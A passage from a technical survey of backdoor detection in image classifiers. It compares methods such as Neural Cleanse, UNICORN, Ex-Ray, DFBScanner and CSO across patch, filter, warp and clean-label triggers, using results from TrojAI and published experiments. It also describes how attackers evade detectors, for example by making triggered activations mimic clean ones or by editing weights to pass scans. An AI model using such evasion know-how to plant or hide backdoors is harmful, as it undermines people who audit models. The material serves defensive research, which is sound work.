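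Images that are not poisoned can also have unusual gradients. Yuan and colleagues added 1,000 images with wrong labels to the target class of a poisoned dataset. Their method still caught every poisoned image, but it also flagged 1.8% of the clean data. Many of those images were mislabelled, and a developer may want to remove them anyway. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' method also responds to adversarial examples and to pictures unlike the training data, so its alarms, like SentiNet's, do not prove that the model has a backdoor.

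## Which types of backdoor are detected reliably

The evidence is strongest for detecting patches and photo filters. Several research groups have detected both in large collections of models, although success depends on the method and the network. The good results for warps come mainly from one experiment with 20 backdoored models, all of the same network design. For sample-specific triggers, clean-label attacks and attacks with a different target for each class, the best evidence is for finding poisoned images in a training set, which doesn't help someone who has only the finished model.

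The table lists results from known numbers of models or known training sets. In rows that give counts of models, a false alarm is a clean model that the method flagged.

| Trigger or attack | Method | Tested on | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Neural Cleanse | 20 backdoored, 20 clean (ResNet-18) | 19 found, 1 false alarm | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
| Patch | K-Arm | Same design | 20 found, no false alarms | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
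| Patch | Neural Cleanse | 8 backdoored, 8 clean (four deeper designs) | 3 found, 2 false alarms | Qiu and colleagues, 2022 |
| Blended | CLIP-Inspector | 10 backdoored, 10 clean (CLIP) | Right target class in at least 9, 1 false alarm | Jindal and colleagues, 2026 |
| Warp | CLIP-Inspector | 10 backdoored, 10 clean (CLIP) | Right target class in 8, 1 false alarm | Jindal and colleagues, 2026 |
| Warp | Neural Cleanse | 20 backdoored, 20 clean (ResNet-18) | 8 found, 1 false alarm | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
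| Warp | UNICORN | Same design | 18 found, 1 false alarm | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
| Feature-space (photo filter) | Neural Cleanse | Same design | 2 found, 1 false alarm | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
| Feature-space (photo filter) | UNICORN | Same design | 20 found, 1 false alarm | Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023 |
| Sample-specific noise | Activation gradients | CIFAR-10 training set, 10% poisoned | 99.6% of poisoned images caught, 0.04% of clean ones flagged | Yuan and colleagues, 2025 |
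| Clean-label (fixed waves) | Activation gradients | CIFAR-10 training set, 5% poisoned | 100% caught, 0.04% flagged | Yuan and colleagues, 2025 |
| Different target for each class (patch) | Activation gradients | CIFAR-10 training set, 10% poisoned | 97.3% caught, 0.02% flagged | Yuan and colleagues, 2025 |

### Patches, filters and warps

Neural Cleanse found 19 of 20 patch backdoors in ResNet-18 networks, but only 3 of 8 in the networks that Qiu and colleagues backdoored, which had between 19 and 152 layers. All eight of those backdoors were strong, with attack success rates above 99%. The greater depth of the networks may explain the misses, because they noticed that the anomaly indices of clean and backdoored networks moved closer together as the networks got deeper. A good result on ResNet-18 therefore does not reliably predict a good result on a much deeper network, even for the easiest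 type of trigger.

Neural Cleanse found 8 of 20 warp backdoors and K-Arm found 9, although neither method can produce a warp. A network that responds to a warp may also respond to a fixed patch that distorts the picture in a similar way, so a patch search can identify the right class without finding the real trigger. Neural Cleanse found only 2 of 20 photo-filter backdoors and K-Arm found none, probably because a small patch can't imitate a colour change over the whole picture.

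UNICORN did well on all three types because its search can represent each of them. FeatureRE, which searches for features that triggered images share, appears to detect a similarly wide range. Reese and colleagues report that its detection accuracy averaged 93% across several datasets and attacks, including patches and warps, but its accuracy on one of these types could be much lower.

Blended triggers are one of the oldest types, but there is little evidence from finished models about how reliably they can be detected. The ten blended models in the table are all CLIP classifiers in which the attacker had trained only a small extra network, so the result may not apply to an ordinary classifier trained from scratch. CEPA tested one such classifier, a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger, and clearly detected the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues mention a transparent overlay on the whole image as an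 easy way to defeat many defences of the time, because those defences assumed a small trigger.

### Sample-specific, clean-label and many-target attacks

A search for one fixed change is poorly suited to detecting sample-specific triggers, because the attacker adds different noise to each image. The search can still succeed if the network has learned something the noise patterns have in common.

How the attacker labelled the poisoned images should matter little once the model is trained, because trigger inversion uses only the model's tendency to assign triggered images to the target class. A clean-label patch that works on 99% of images should therefore be about as easy to reconstruct as a patch planted with false labels. In practice, many clean-label backdoors work less well, and a trigger that often fails is harder to find.

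Attacks with a different target for each class are harder to detect, whatever the trigger's shape. In the digit-plus-one attack from *BadNets*, the trigger makes the model classify each digit as the next one. To test whether 4 is a target, Neural Cleanse searches for a single change that makes the model classify images of every other digit as 4. The attacker's patch does this only for 3s, one of the nine other digits, so the search is unlikely to settle on it. Even if it did, no class would stand out, because all ten are targets.

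Searching each pair of classes separately fixes the first problem, because the patch is a complete solution to the search from class 3 to class 4. It also helps with the second, since only 10 of the 90 pairs contain the backdoor and the other 80 provide a baseline. Xiang and colleagues' 2019 rule would still have trouble, because it excludes only the nine largest scores from its fit. The tenth backdoored pair's score would remain and could stretch the fitted curve.

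### The TrojAI image rounds

The TrojAI contests provide larger samples than most papers, and the organisers ran the submitted detectors on models the teams had not seen. The table shows the AUCs that Reese and colleagues report for trigger inversion in the image-classification rounds. About half the models in the programme had backdoors.

| Round | Models in test set | Purdue | SRI | Indiana University |
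|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 144 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 288 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 288 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | 216 | – | 0.86 | – |

The Purdue team's results are very stable, and SRI's are close to them. The Indiana team also used trigger inversion but did far worse on the same models. So the rounds show that these backdoors were detectable, but not that trigger inversion in general detects them.

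The contest also scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes. For each model, a detector gives a probability that the model has a backdoor, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. Always answering 0.5 scores 0.69, assuming natural logarithms. Purdue scored between 0.30 and 0.34. Indiana scored 6.19, 1.54 and 1.35, so its probabilities were less useful than a constant 0.5, even though it ranked the models better than chance. The average of 6.19 probably comes from wrong answers given with near certainty. For example, a detector that gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million gets a penalty of 13.8 for that model.

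The organisers used two families of trigger. The first is a coloured polygon, an ordinary patch that varies in shape and position. For the early rounds, they made images by pasting a traffic sign onto a street photograph and adding the polygon to the sign or the background. The second family consists of colour filters, such as a sepia tone, which the organisers call Instagram triggers. Their account of the image triggers mentions no warps or sample-specific noise, and they gave the poisoned images false labels. An AUC of 0.9 in these rounds is therefore evidence only about patches and filters.

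Many of the triggers were also harder than a plain patch:

- A class-conditional trigger works only on images of one source class.
- A spatial-conditional trigger works only in a certain place, such as the bottom left of the sign.
- A spectral-conditional trigger works only in a certain colour, so that a red polygon activates the backdoor and a blue one doesn't.

To teach the networks these conditions, the organisers also added triggers to images where the triggers should have no effect, and kept the correct labels. A model could have up to four triggers, each with its own source and target class.

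The organisers made the task easier in another respect. Ordinary misclassifications had been causing many false alarms, so the organisers trained the models to resist adversarial examples as far as was reasonable and required high accuracy on clean images. A model from a public repository may have been neither trained nor screened in this way.

### Filters were easier to detect in 2022

Each AUC pools all the triggers in a round, but the evaluators also studied which models the detectors got wrong. For the September 2022 round, they took 96 good submissions (average AUC 0.92) from six teams. They trained decision trees to predict from a model's properties whether a submission would classify it correctly, then measured how much each property changed the prediction.

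Reese and colleagues report that accuracy on backdoored models without any Instagram trigger was more than 20% lower. Both polygons and filters that covered only a small region were harder to detect than filters that covered the whole image. The researchers conclude that changing the entire image may be a poor way to avoid detection.

In the 2023 experiment, by contrast, Neural Cleanse and K-Arm found nearly all the patches but almost no filter backdoors. The results may differ because the 96 submissions included detectors that do not reconstruct triggers, and teams could develop their detectors on 288 example models from the round. A filter may leave obvious traces in a network that a patch search cannot find. A user of Neural Cleanse would still miss the filter, even if another kind of detector finds it easily.

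Accuracy also varied with network design. The Indiana team's submissions correctly classified 95% of the ResNet-50 models, but only 77% of the vision transformers and 67% of the MobileNet v2 models. Across all teams, accuracy was 76% for models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% for models with more. Most of the published tests in the comparison by type use ten classes, which could explain some of the differences between their results and the contest's.

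### What makes a backdoor detectable

The report by Reese and colleagues also includes the Indiana team's theory of why some backdoors are easier to detect than others. The theory compares the probability distribution of normal images and labels with the distribution the backdoored network has in effect learned, which also includes triggered images with the attacker's label. The distance $d$ between the two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. According to the theory, this distance determines how detectable the backdoor is, so a backdoor with a small distance is hard to detect.

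Let $B$ be the set of clean images that the trigger would send to the target class, and $\Pr(B)$ their share of normal data. Three further quantities describe the backdoor:

- $\kappa$ is how many times rarer the triggered images are in normal data than the clean images in $B$. A bright polygon in an odd place has a large $\kappa$.
- $\beta$ is how much weight the network has learned to give triggered images, relative to how common their clean originals are.
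- $\Delta$ measures how different the network's outputs on triggered images are from the correct ones.

If $\kappa\beta\ge 1$, which is usually true, then

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{Z}-\frac{1-\Delta}{\kappa}\right)\Pr(B)\;\le\; d\;\le\;\frac{\beta}{Z}\Pr(B)$$

where $Z = 1-\Pr(B)/\kappa+\beta\Pr(B)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are ten equally common classes, with $\beta=0.1$, $\kappa=1{,}000$ and $\Delta=1$. If the trigger works on all nine classes other than the target, $\Pr(B)$ is 0.9 and the two bounds coincide at $d=0.083$. If it works on only one source class, $\Pr(B)$ is 0.1 and $d$ is 0.010, about an eighth as large. This fits the general experience that source-specific backdoors are hard to detect. Qiu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most defences, including Neural Cleanse, were ineffective against them.

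In practice, three things affect the distance.

Reliable detection depends partly on how many variants of the trigger work. If a slightly shifted or recoloured patch also activates the backdoor, a gradient search has more working triggers to find and is more likely to find one. The spatial and spectral conditions in TrojAI remove many of these variants. Nguyen and Tran removed variants of their warp trigger by training the network to ignore every warp except the exact one. Attackers can also train a backdoor specifically to resist gradient searches.

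Detection also depends on how far the trigger moves an image from normal data. In the example with nine source classes and $\Delta=0.5$, the lower bound is 0.082 for a trigger with $\kappa=1{,}000$, but 0.064 for a natural-looking one with $\kappa=20$. An artificial colour filter over the whole picture should have a large $\kappa$, which agrees with the 2022 contest results. A convincing sunset should have a smaller $\kappa$, because the normal data may already contain sunsets.

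The last influence is the backdoor's side effects on clean images, for which a backdoored network may give different outputs from a clean one. These differences increase $\beta$. K-Arm's pre-screening relies on one of them, a higher output for the target class.

The distance is a property of the backdoor, so the theory can suggest which backdoors a good detector ought to find, but it cannot predict the results of a particular method. A search limited to patches will miss even a filter with a large distance, and a search that gets stuck may miss a patch with a large distance.

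Poisoning a larger share of the training images should increase $\beta$ and make detection easier, but the contest data test this only weakly. In the February 2021 round, this share changed detection accuracy by an average of 8.4%, but Reese and colleagues contradict themselves about the direction. They write in their discussion that detection gets harder as the share grows, while they list models with a low share among the difficult ones in their conclusion.

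### Traces in the image, the activations and the weights

Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, looked for traces of ten attacks rather than judging the attacks by whether a defence caught them. They measured how much each trigger changes the image, how far triggered images lie from clean ones in the network's activations, and whether the backdoor depends on a few conspicuous channels or weights. The table summarises their findings on ResNet-18.

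| Attacks | Trace in the image | Trace in the activations | Trace in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blended | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Warp and reduced colour levels | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive patch and blended | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Style trigger and edited weights | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

Every family of backdoor left more than a small trace in at least one place. Ordinary patches and blended triggers left strong traces inside the network, which may be one reason so many kinds of detector find them. Warps are hard for people to see, but they still leave traces in the activations and weights that a detector can use. The adaptive attacks are versions of the patch and blended attacks that make the activations of triggered images hard to distinguish from those of clean images, so a detector that relies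 on separating the two groups is likely to have trouble with them.

Clean-label attacks show the opposite pattern from patches, with large changes to the image and small traces in the weights. The small traces are mainly due to Grond, which is designed to spread the backdoor through the network. Narcissus, the other clean-label attack in the study, uses a weaker version of its trigger in the training images than when activating the backdoor, so someone who inspects only the training images would underestimate how visible the trigger will be.

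Of the poisoning attacks, the sunset-style attack by Cheng and colleagues succeeded most consistently. Its success rate was at least 99.5% on all four datasets, even with only 0.3% of the training images poisoned. It also left strong traces in the activations. Methods like FeatureRE and CEPA search the activations, so they might detect the attack, but the traces alone don't show that they would.

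### Backdoors that barely work

Tajalli and colleagues also show why a comparison of backdoor types should state the attack success rate. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-18 with 0.3% of the training images poisoned, or 2% for reduced colour levels on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
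| Blended | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.2% | 73.5% |
| Reduced colour levels | 69.5% | 88.0% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| Adaptive patch | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Narcissus (clean-label) | 98.9% | 33.1% | 99.0% | 13.6% |

The trigger in the Imagenette model with reduced colour levels works on only 1% of images, so a detector that passes the model as clean has made no serious mistake. Counting this result as a miss makes the detector look worse than it is, and an attacker's paper that reports it as successful evasion exaggerates the attack.

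More poisoning doesn't always help the attacker. When Tajalli and colleagues raised the poisoning rate for the adaptive patch from 0.3% to 5%, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.2% to 30.1%. Testing at only one poisoning rate can therefore be misleading about both the attack and the detector.

Warps lowered clean accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 a buyer who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop. With 5% of the images poisoned, the warped CIFAR-100 model had a clean accuracy of 66.8%, compared with 73.3% for the clean model and 72.9% for the patch model. On CIFAR-10 the warp lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points, which most buyers would not notice.

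The traces also depend on the network. Tajalli and colleagues ranked eight attacks by their traces in the activations of different networks. The rankings for ResNet-18 and VGG16 agreed on the order of about 24 of the 28 possible pairs of attacks. The rankings for ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer agreed on only about 19, compared with 14 expected by chance. Several attacks worked much less well on the transformer, which may explain part of the disagreement. Whatever the cause, the order of difficulty in convolutional networks may not hold for transformers.

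### Looking for every type in the last layer

A detector could avoid depending on the trigger type by looking for an effect that all backdoors share. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, argue that successful triggers produce the kind of common shift in activations that CEPA looks for. In their example, a ResNet-18 with a patch backdoor, the trigger clearly changed the activations of a neuron near the output, while the same patch had almost no effect on that neuron in a clean network.

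Removing the shift can repair a network. In a simplified model with two classes, removing more of it provably returns more triggered images to their true class. But a detector must first flag the network and reconstruct the trigger, so the repair can't be applied to types of backdoor that the detector misses.

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, look for the effect of this shift on the network's last layer. That layer gives each class $i$ a list of weights $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, called the bias. If the trigger changes an image's features from $f(x)$ to $f(x)+\delta$, the target class $t$ beats another class $j$ by

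$$(w_t-w_j)\cdot f(x)+(w_t-w_j)\cdot\delta+(b_t-b_j)$$

Suppose that, without the trigger and ignoring the biases, the network scores the true class 4 higher than the target class, so the first term is −4. If the trigger produces a strong shift that adds 6, the target class scores 2 higher than the true class. If a fainter trigger adds only 2, the target class still scores 2 lower, and training has to increase the weights along $\delta$ or make the target class's bias more than 2 higher than the true class's. Different types of trigger can therefore change the last layer in different ways.

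Yu and colleagues found that the signs of a backdoor varied among the CIFAR-10 networks they examined. In some, the target class had unusually large weights, while in a ResNet-18 with a blended trigger it had an unusually large bias instead. In two other networks, one with a sample-specific trigger and one with a trigger that reduced colour levels, the weights had an unusually long tail of low values. An older test that uses only the average weight of each class would miss some of these backdoors.

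DFBScanner combines several such measurements and compares them with those of clean networks. It uses no gradients or images and takes about a millisecond per model. The benchmark contained more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 20 trigger types, 12 network designs and four datasets. Some attacks used one target, and others used a different target for each class. DFBScanner detected 97.17% of the backdoored models, with a false alarm rate of 0.95%. On the same benchmark, existing detectors that need images found fewer than 45.33%, and those that need no images found fewer than 64.08%.

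The low rates for the older detectors are perhaps the more important finding for this comparison, because many of those detectors had done well in their own papers. These rates are consistent with the gap between Neural Cleanse's results on ResNet-18 and on deeper networks. But Yu and colleagues designed both the benchmark and the winning detector, and they chose the detector's measurements by checking which ones worked in different settings. An independent test on new attacks would show how much of the detector's advantage comes from that choice.

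A detector that catches 97% of backdoored models overall can still miss most models with one type of backdoor. With 5,000 models spread evenly over 20 types, there would be 250 models of each type and about 140 misses in total. If all the misses were of one type, the detector would fail on 57% of the models of that type.

An attacker who knows about a weight scan can also change the weights to pass it. Reese and colleagues list this as a general weakness of weight analysis, along with the need for varied example models when the detector is a trained classifier. They add that weight analysis gives only a level of suspicion, whereas trigger inversion produces a trigger that can be tested on other images. They suggest using a quick weight scan to flag models and trigger inversion to check them. If the inversion search cannot represent the type of trigger used, however, this check would wrongly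 clear a model that the scan had correctly flagged.

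## Why detection varies with the target class

A detector may flag one backdoored network and miss another that has the same patch trigger and attack success rate but a different target class. This is because the detector compares the target class's score with the scores of the other classes. The result therefore depends on how easily images can be altered to be classified as the target without a backdoor, and how easily they can be altered to be classified as the other classes.

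Suppose a scan of a clean ten-class network gives mask sizes of 20, 60, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110 and 120. An attacker then trains the same kind of network with a patch of size 16, and the mask sizes of the other nine classes stay the same.

- If the target is the class that scored 100, its score drops to 16 and its anomaly index is 2.4. But the innocent class that scored 20 has an index of 2.3, so the detector flags both classes and can hardly tell them apart.
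- If the target is the class that scored 20, its score drops only from 20 to 16, and its index is 4.1. This looks like a much clearer detection, but the index of that class in the clean network was already 3.9. The detector would have flagged the network with or without the backdoor.

Clean classes can differ this much in practice. In the clean Caltech101 model that Jindal and colleagues scanned, a faint change could move more than four times as many images to one class as to another.

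### Natural triggers

A class with a small mask in a clean network has a natural trigger. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows one from a downloaded ImageNet classifier. A 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of the image makes the network classify 78% of hummingbirds as juncos, another small bird. When enlarged, the patch resembles a junco's eye and beak.

Natural triggers are unavoidable in principle, because a good classifier should label any photograph "junco" if a picture of a junco covers 80% of it. The minimum covered area needed varies, and less of the photograph has to change when its original class resembles the target class.

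Similar-looking traffic signs made false positives a severe problem in the TrojAI contest. In one clean network from the second round, two classes were blue octagons that differed only in the small symbol at the centre. ABS reconstructed a patch that resembled the other sign's symbol, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor. Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in that round's training set had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones.

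A stricter limit on trigger size does not solve this. The planted polygons in the same round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels, so a detector that accepts only small triggers misses some of them. When Liu and colleagues set ABS to search for triggers of up to 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean networks. *Advancing Security in AI Systems* (2024) also attributes many false alarms by TABOR and another detector, DLTND, to small natural features that behave like triggers.

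Reese and colleagues use the term "natural trojans" more broadly, for weaknesses that a network acquires by learning a wrong shortcut from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. The programme's evaluators looked for candidate weaknesses of this kind and probed them with patch attacks. An attacker can exploit a natural trojan in much the same way as a planted one, and Reese and colleagues conclude that this makes the distinction between a flawed model and an attacked one less clear. They add that some of the methods developed to find backdoors can also help to find and fix ordinary flaws.

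Whether a natural trigger is a false alarm depends on the user's purpose. A user checking whether a vendor tampered with a network needs to exclude natural triggers, but one checking whether a sticker could fool a camera may want to know about both natural and planted triggers.

Natural triggers and injected backdoors may also need different repairs. Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five backdoored CIFAR-10 networks to ignore the triggers a scan had found, then scanned them again. The average size of the smallest trigger rose from 19 to 97 in the backdoored networks, but only from 25.8 to 60.2 in the clean ones, which also lost more accuracy (2.8 percentage points, compared with 1.0). This makes sense if a natural trigger consists of features the network needs to recognise the class, although ten networks is a small sample.

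### A false source class

Natural triggers can also confuse a scan of a network that has a backdoor. In their 2023 work on repairing networks, Li and colleagues scanned every pair of classes in a CIFAR-10 network whose backdoor caused images of each class to be classified as the next class. For target class 1 (cars), the scan correctly flagged class 0 (planes) as a source, with a trigger of size 3.02. It also wrongly flagged class 8 (ships), which the attacker had mapped to class 9, with a trigger of size 7.95. The attacker's own patch covered nine pixels, so the false trigger would also have passed a limit of nine pixels.

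To check whether the same planted patch affected both planes and ships, Li and colleagues searched for one trigger that made the classifier label both as cars. If the patch was shared, this joint trigger should also have been small. Its size was 27.18, which was too large, so they kept only the class pair with the smaller individual trigger.

This check can remove a false source class from a real detection, but it can't show that a clean network has no backdoor. If two clean classes each had a natural trigger for cars, the rule would discard one and keep the other. The backdoor also confounds the example of a natural trigger. The network had learned to classify ships with the patch as trucks, which look rather like cars, and this may have made it easier to get ships misclassified as cars.

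### How Ex-Ray recognises a natural trigger

Ex-Ray, Liu and colleagues' method, examines the internal features used by a trigger that another detector has reconstructed. A beak-like patch that makes the classifier label hummingbirds as juncos uses features that already distinguish the two birds. By contrast, a purple polygon planted as a backdoor trigger should use features that have little to do with the difference between its source and target classes.

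To find the features that separate two classes, Ex-Ray swaps activations between images. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of image $x$ at a late layer, and let $h$ be the rest of the network. The method looks for the smallest mask $M$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that

$$h\big((1-M)\odot g(x_s)+M\odot g(x_t)\big)=t$$

$$h\big(M\odot g(x_s)+(1-M)\odot g(x_t)\big)=s$$

where $x_s$ is an image of the source class $s$ and $x_t$ is an image of the target class $t$. In words, exchanging only the features in the mask must turn each image into the other class. A mask of all ones always works, because it exchanges everything. Ex-Ray starts there and uses gradient descent to shrink the mask.

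The full procedure has five steps.

1. Take a trigger that moves images from $s$ to $t$, as found by a detector such as ABS or Neural Cleanse.
2. Find the mask $M_1$ that separates clean images of $s$ from clean images of $t$.
3. Find the mask $M_2$ that separates clean images of $s$ from the same images with the trigger.
4. Call the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},M_{2,i})>\beta\,\min\Big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\Big)$$

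5. If they don't, try each mask in the other's place. Call the trigger natural if both masks still change the class in more than 80% of cases, in both directions.

The network counts as clean if all its reconstructed triggers are natural. The method includes the fifth step because the search for a mask is partly random and may find different features that have the same effect.

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and $M_1=(0,0,1,0,1)$. If a trigger gives $M_2=(0,0,1,0,0.5)$, the overlap and the size of the smaller mask are both 1.5. The ratio is 1, so the trigger is natural. If another trigger gives $M_2=(1,1,0,0,0.5)$, the overlap is 0.5 and the smaller mask has size 2. The ratio is 0.25, so with a threshold $\beta$ of, for example, 0.8, Ex-Ray treats this trigger as planted unless the fifth step overrules it.

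Both equations are needed because a trigger can change an image's class either by adding features of the target or by suppressing features of the source. A mask that satisfies only the first equation can miss the suppressed features. In one clean network, two masks computed from the first equation alone had only one feature map in common, although the trigger was natural. The masks that satisfied both equations overlapped a great deal.

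### Ex-Ray's gains and losses

Liu and colleagues tested Ex-Ray on top of ABS and set the size limit high so that ABS would find most backdoors and many natural triggers.

| Networks | Backdoors found by ABS | Still found with Ex-Ray | Clean networks flagged by ABS | Still flagged with Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 2, polygons | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| TrojAI round 2, filters | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
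| TrojAI round 3, polygons | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| TrojAI round 3, filters | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| TrojAI round 4, polygons | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| TrojAI round 4, filters | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |
| ImageNet, patches | 7 of 7 | 7 | 7 of 17 | 0 |

Ex-Ray removed between 78% and 100% of the false alarms but lost up to 30% of the correct detections. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how common backdoors are. Based on the round 2 polygon figures, if 1 network in 100 has a backdoor, about 2% of ABS's alarms would be correct without Ex-Ray and 17% with it. A user who must not miss a backdoor might still prefer ABS without Ex-Ray.

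The gains look large because of the starting point, since ABS with a tighter size limit would have produced fewer false alarms for Ex-Ray to remove. The contest's hidden test sets give a fairer comparison, because Liu and colleagues tuned the combined system beforehand on the training sets. Adding Ex-Ray raised the AUC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. ABS alone did best in round 3, where the organisers had first trained the networks to resist adversarial examples, partly to suppress natural triggers. In round 4 they supplied only 2 to 5 clean images, down from 10 to 20, and with so few images a search easily finds a change that works on all of them by chance.

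Ex-Ray also helps other detectors, though less. With Neural Cleanse on the round 2 polygons, it reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 of the 552 clean networks, but correct detections also fell, from 180 to 127. Ex-Ray can't recover a backdoor that the first detector missed, so it suits a detector that flags too many clean networks.

Liu and colleagues tried simpler comparisons, which did worse than Ex-Ray. They used integrated gradients and other attribution methods to pick the most important features, then measured how far triggered images were from target images in those features. On the round 2 polygons, integrated gradients kept fewer correct detections (172) and more false alarms (29) than Ex-Ray. Attribution finds features that matter for a class, but two similar classes share many of those features, and the comparison needs the ones that differ.

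Two of Ex-Ray's failures show how detection depends on the classes involved. In one clean network, the source and target signs looked so alike, even in their central symbols, that an arbitrary small change was enough to switch the network's classification between them. The change resembled neither sign, so Ex-Ray wrongly identified it as a planted trigger. In a backdoored network, the source and target signs differed mainly in having a red or a white border, and the planted trigger was a red polygon. Its features overlapped with the ordinary difference between the classes, so Ex-Ray classified the network as clean. The same trigger would probably have been easy to recognise if the classes had differed in shape.

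That failure was accidental, but an attacker could cause it deliberately. Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network so that triggered images had activations similar to those of clean target images. As they trained more strongly for this similarity, the combined detector still found the backdoor, but its false alarm rate on 20 clean networks rose from 0% to 65%. However, at the training strength that produced the 65% rate, the backdoored network's accuracy on clean images fell from 89% to 82%.

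Ex-Ray also makes it practical to search for triggers as large as ordinary objects. In a composite attack, the trigger is two ordinary objects appearing together, such as a car and a plane, and the target is a third class. ABS found all five such backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks when the trigger could cover 600 of the 1,024 pixels, but it also flagged all 20 clean networks. Ex-Ray reduced the false alarms to four and kept all five detections. One trigger recovered for the bird class contained wheels.

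### Class subspace orthogonalisation

Ex-Ray sorts the triggers after the search finishes. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025) introduces CSO, which changes the search so that it avoids a class's ordinary features.

MMBD, a detector from 2024, needs no clean images. For each class, it uses gradient ascent to search for an artificial image that makes the class's output exceed the highest output among the other classes by as much as possible. This margin is the class's score, and it should be unusually high for a backdoor's target class.

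In MMBD, the trigger adds to the margin that the class's own features already produce, so a target class with weak features may score below a clean class with strong ones. A search for small masks is affected differently, because a planted patch sets an upper limit on the mask size whatever the target class looks like.

Yang and colleagues explain their remedy with a linear classifier, in which the output for class $k$ is $w_k\cdot y$ for an input $y$ of length 1. They assume that a clean class's weights $w_k$ are a combination of its training images, while the target's weights also contain a triggered image. Suppose the features are fur, wings and the trigger, and a clean class has weights $(6,0,0)$ while the target class has $(0,4,3)$. Each class's highest possible output is the length of its weight vector, which is 6 for the clean class and 5 for the target, so the detector would flag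 the wrong class.

Now restrict the search for each class to inputs at right angles to all of that class's clean training images:

$$\max_y\; w_k\cdot y\qquad\text{with } \lVert y\rVert_2=1\ \text{ and }\ y\cdot y^{(k)}_i=0\ \text{ for every } i$$

where $y^{(k)}_i$ is the $i$-th clean image of class $k$. The clean class can no longer use fur, and its highest output falls to 0. The target can't use wings, but the trigger still gives it an output of 3. The same restriction therefore deals with both problems, the weak backdoor and the clean class that scores high.

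In a deep network, the features of different classes overlap, so CSO uses a penalty instead of a strict rule.

1. For a candidate class $t$, take about ten clean images and compute their activations $a(x)$ at the last convolutional layer.
2. Learn a mask $v_t$ over these activations. The masked activations alone should be enough for the network to recognise the class, and the remaining ones should not be.
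3. Run the detector's usual search with a penalty for resembling the masked activations:

$$C_t(z)=\frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x\in D_t}\max\big(0,\ \cos\big(a(z),\,v_t\odot a(x)\big)\big)$$

4. Compare the class scores as before.

Here $z$ is the image the search is adjusting and $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$. The cosine is 1 if the activations point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. MMBD with CSO maximises the margin minus $\lambda C_t(z)$, with $\lambda=400$.

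For Neural Cleanse, $z$ is a clean image from another class with the current mask and pattern applied. The penalty discourages the search from drawing a junco's beak to reach the junco class, so a natural trigger should become harder to find. The search should still be able to find a planted patch unrelated to juncos.

MMBD with CSO needs a separate mask for each class. In a particularly difficult patch attack, it detected 70% of the backdoors with separate masks and 36% with a common mask. Five clean images per class worked about as well as ten. With a single image per class, the false alarm rate rose from 4% to 30%.

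### Results on three datasets

Yang and colleagues trained ten backdoored networks for each attack and ten clean ones for each dataset. They scanned every network five times, each from a different random starting point, and counted a detection only if the detector also identified the correct target class. They poisoned close to the fewest images needed for an attack success rate of about 90%, such as 50 out of 50,000 for a CIFAR-10 patch.

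The table averages the results over the attacks in each group. About half of the attacks with restricted sources also used cover images to confine the backdoor to its source classes.

| | MMBD | MMBD with CSO | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all source classes | 72% | 85% | 55% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10, one source class | 27% | 70% | 43% | 59% |
| German traffic signs, all source classes | 64% | 83% | 64% | 73% |
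| German traffic signs, seven source classes | 46% | 79% | 50% | 65% |
| Tiny ImageNet (40 classes), all source classes | 69% | 82% | 58% | 64% |
| Tiny ImageNet (40 classes), seven source classes | 45% | 75% | 64% | 74% |
| False alarms, CIFAR-10 | 14% | 4% | 28% | 30% |
| False alarms, German traffic signs | 24% | 14% | 38% | 26% |
| False alarms, Tiny ImageNet | 22% | 12% | 90% | 72% |

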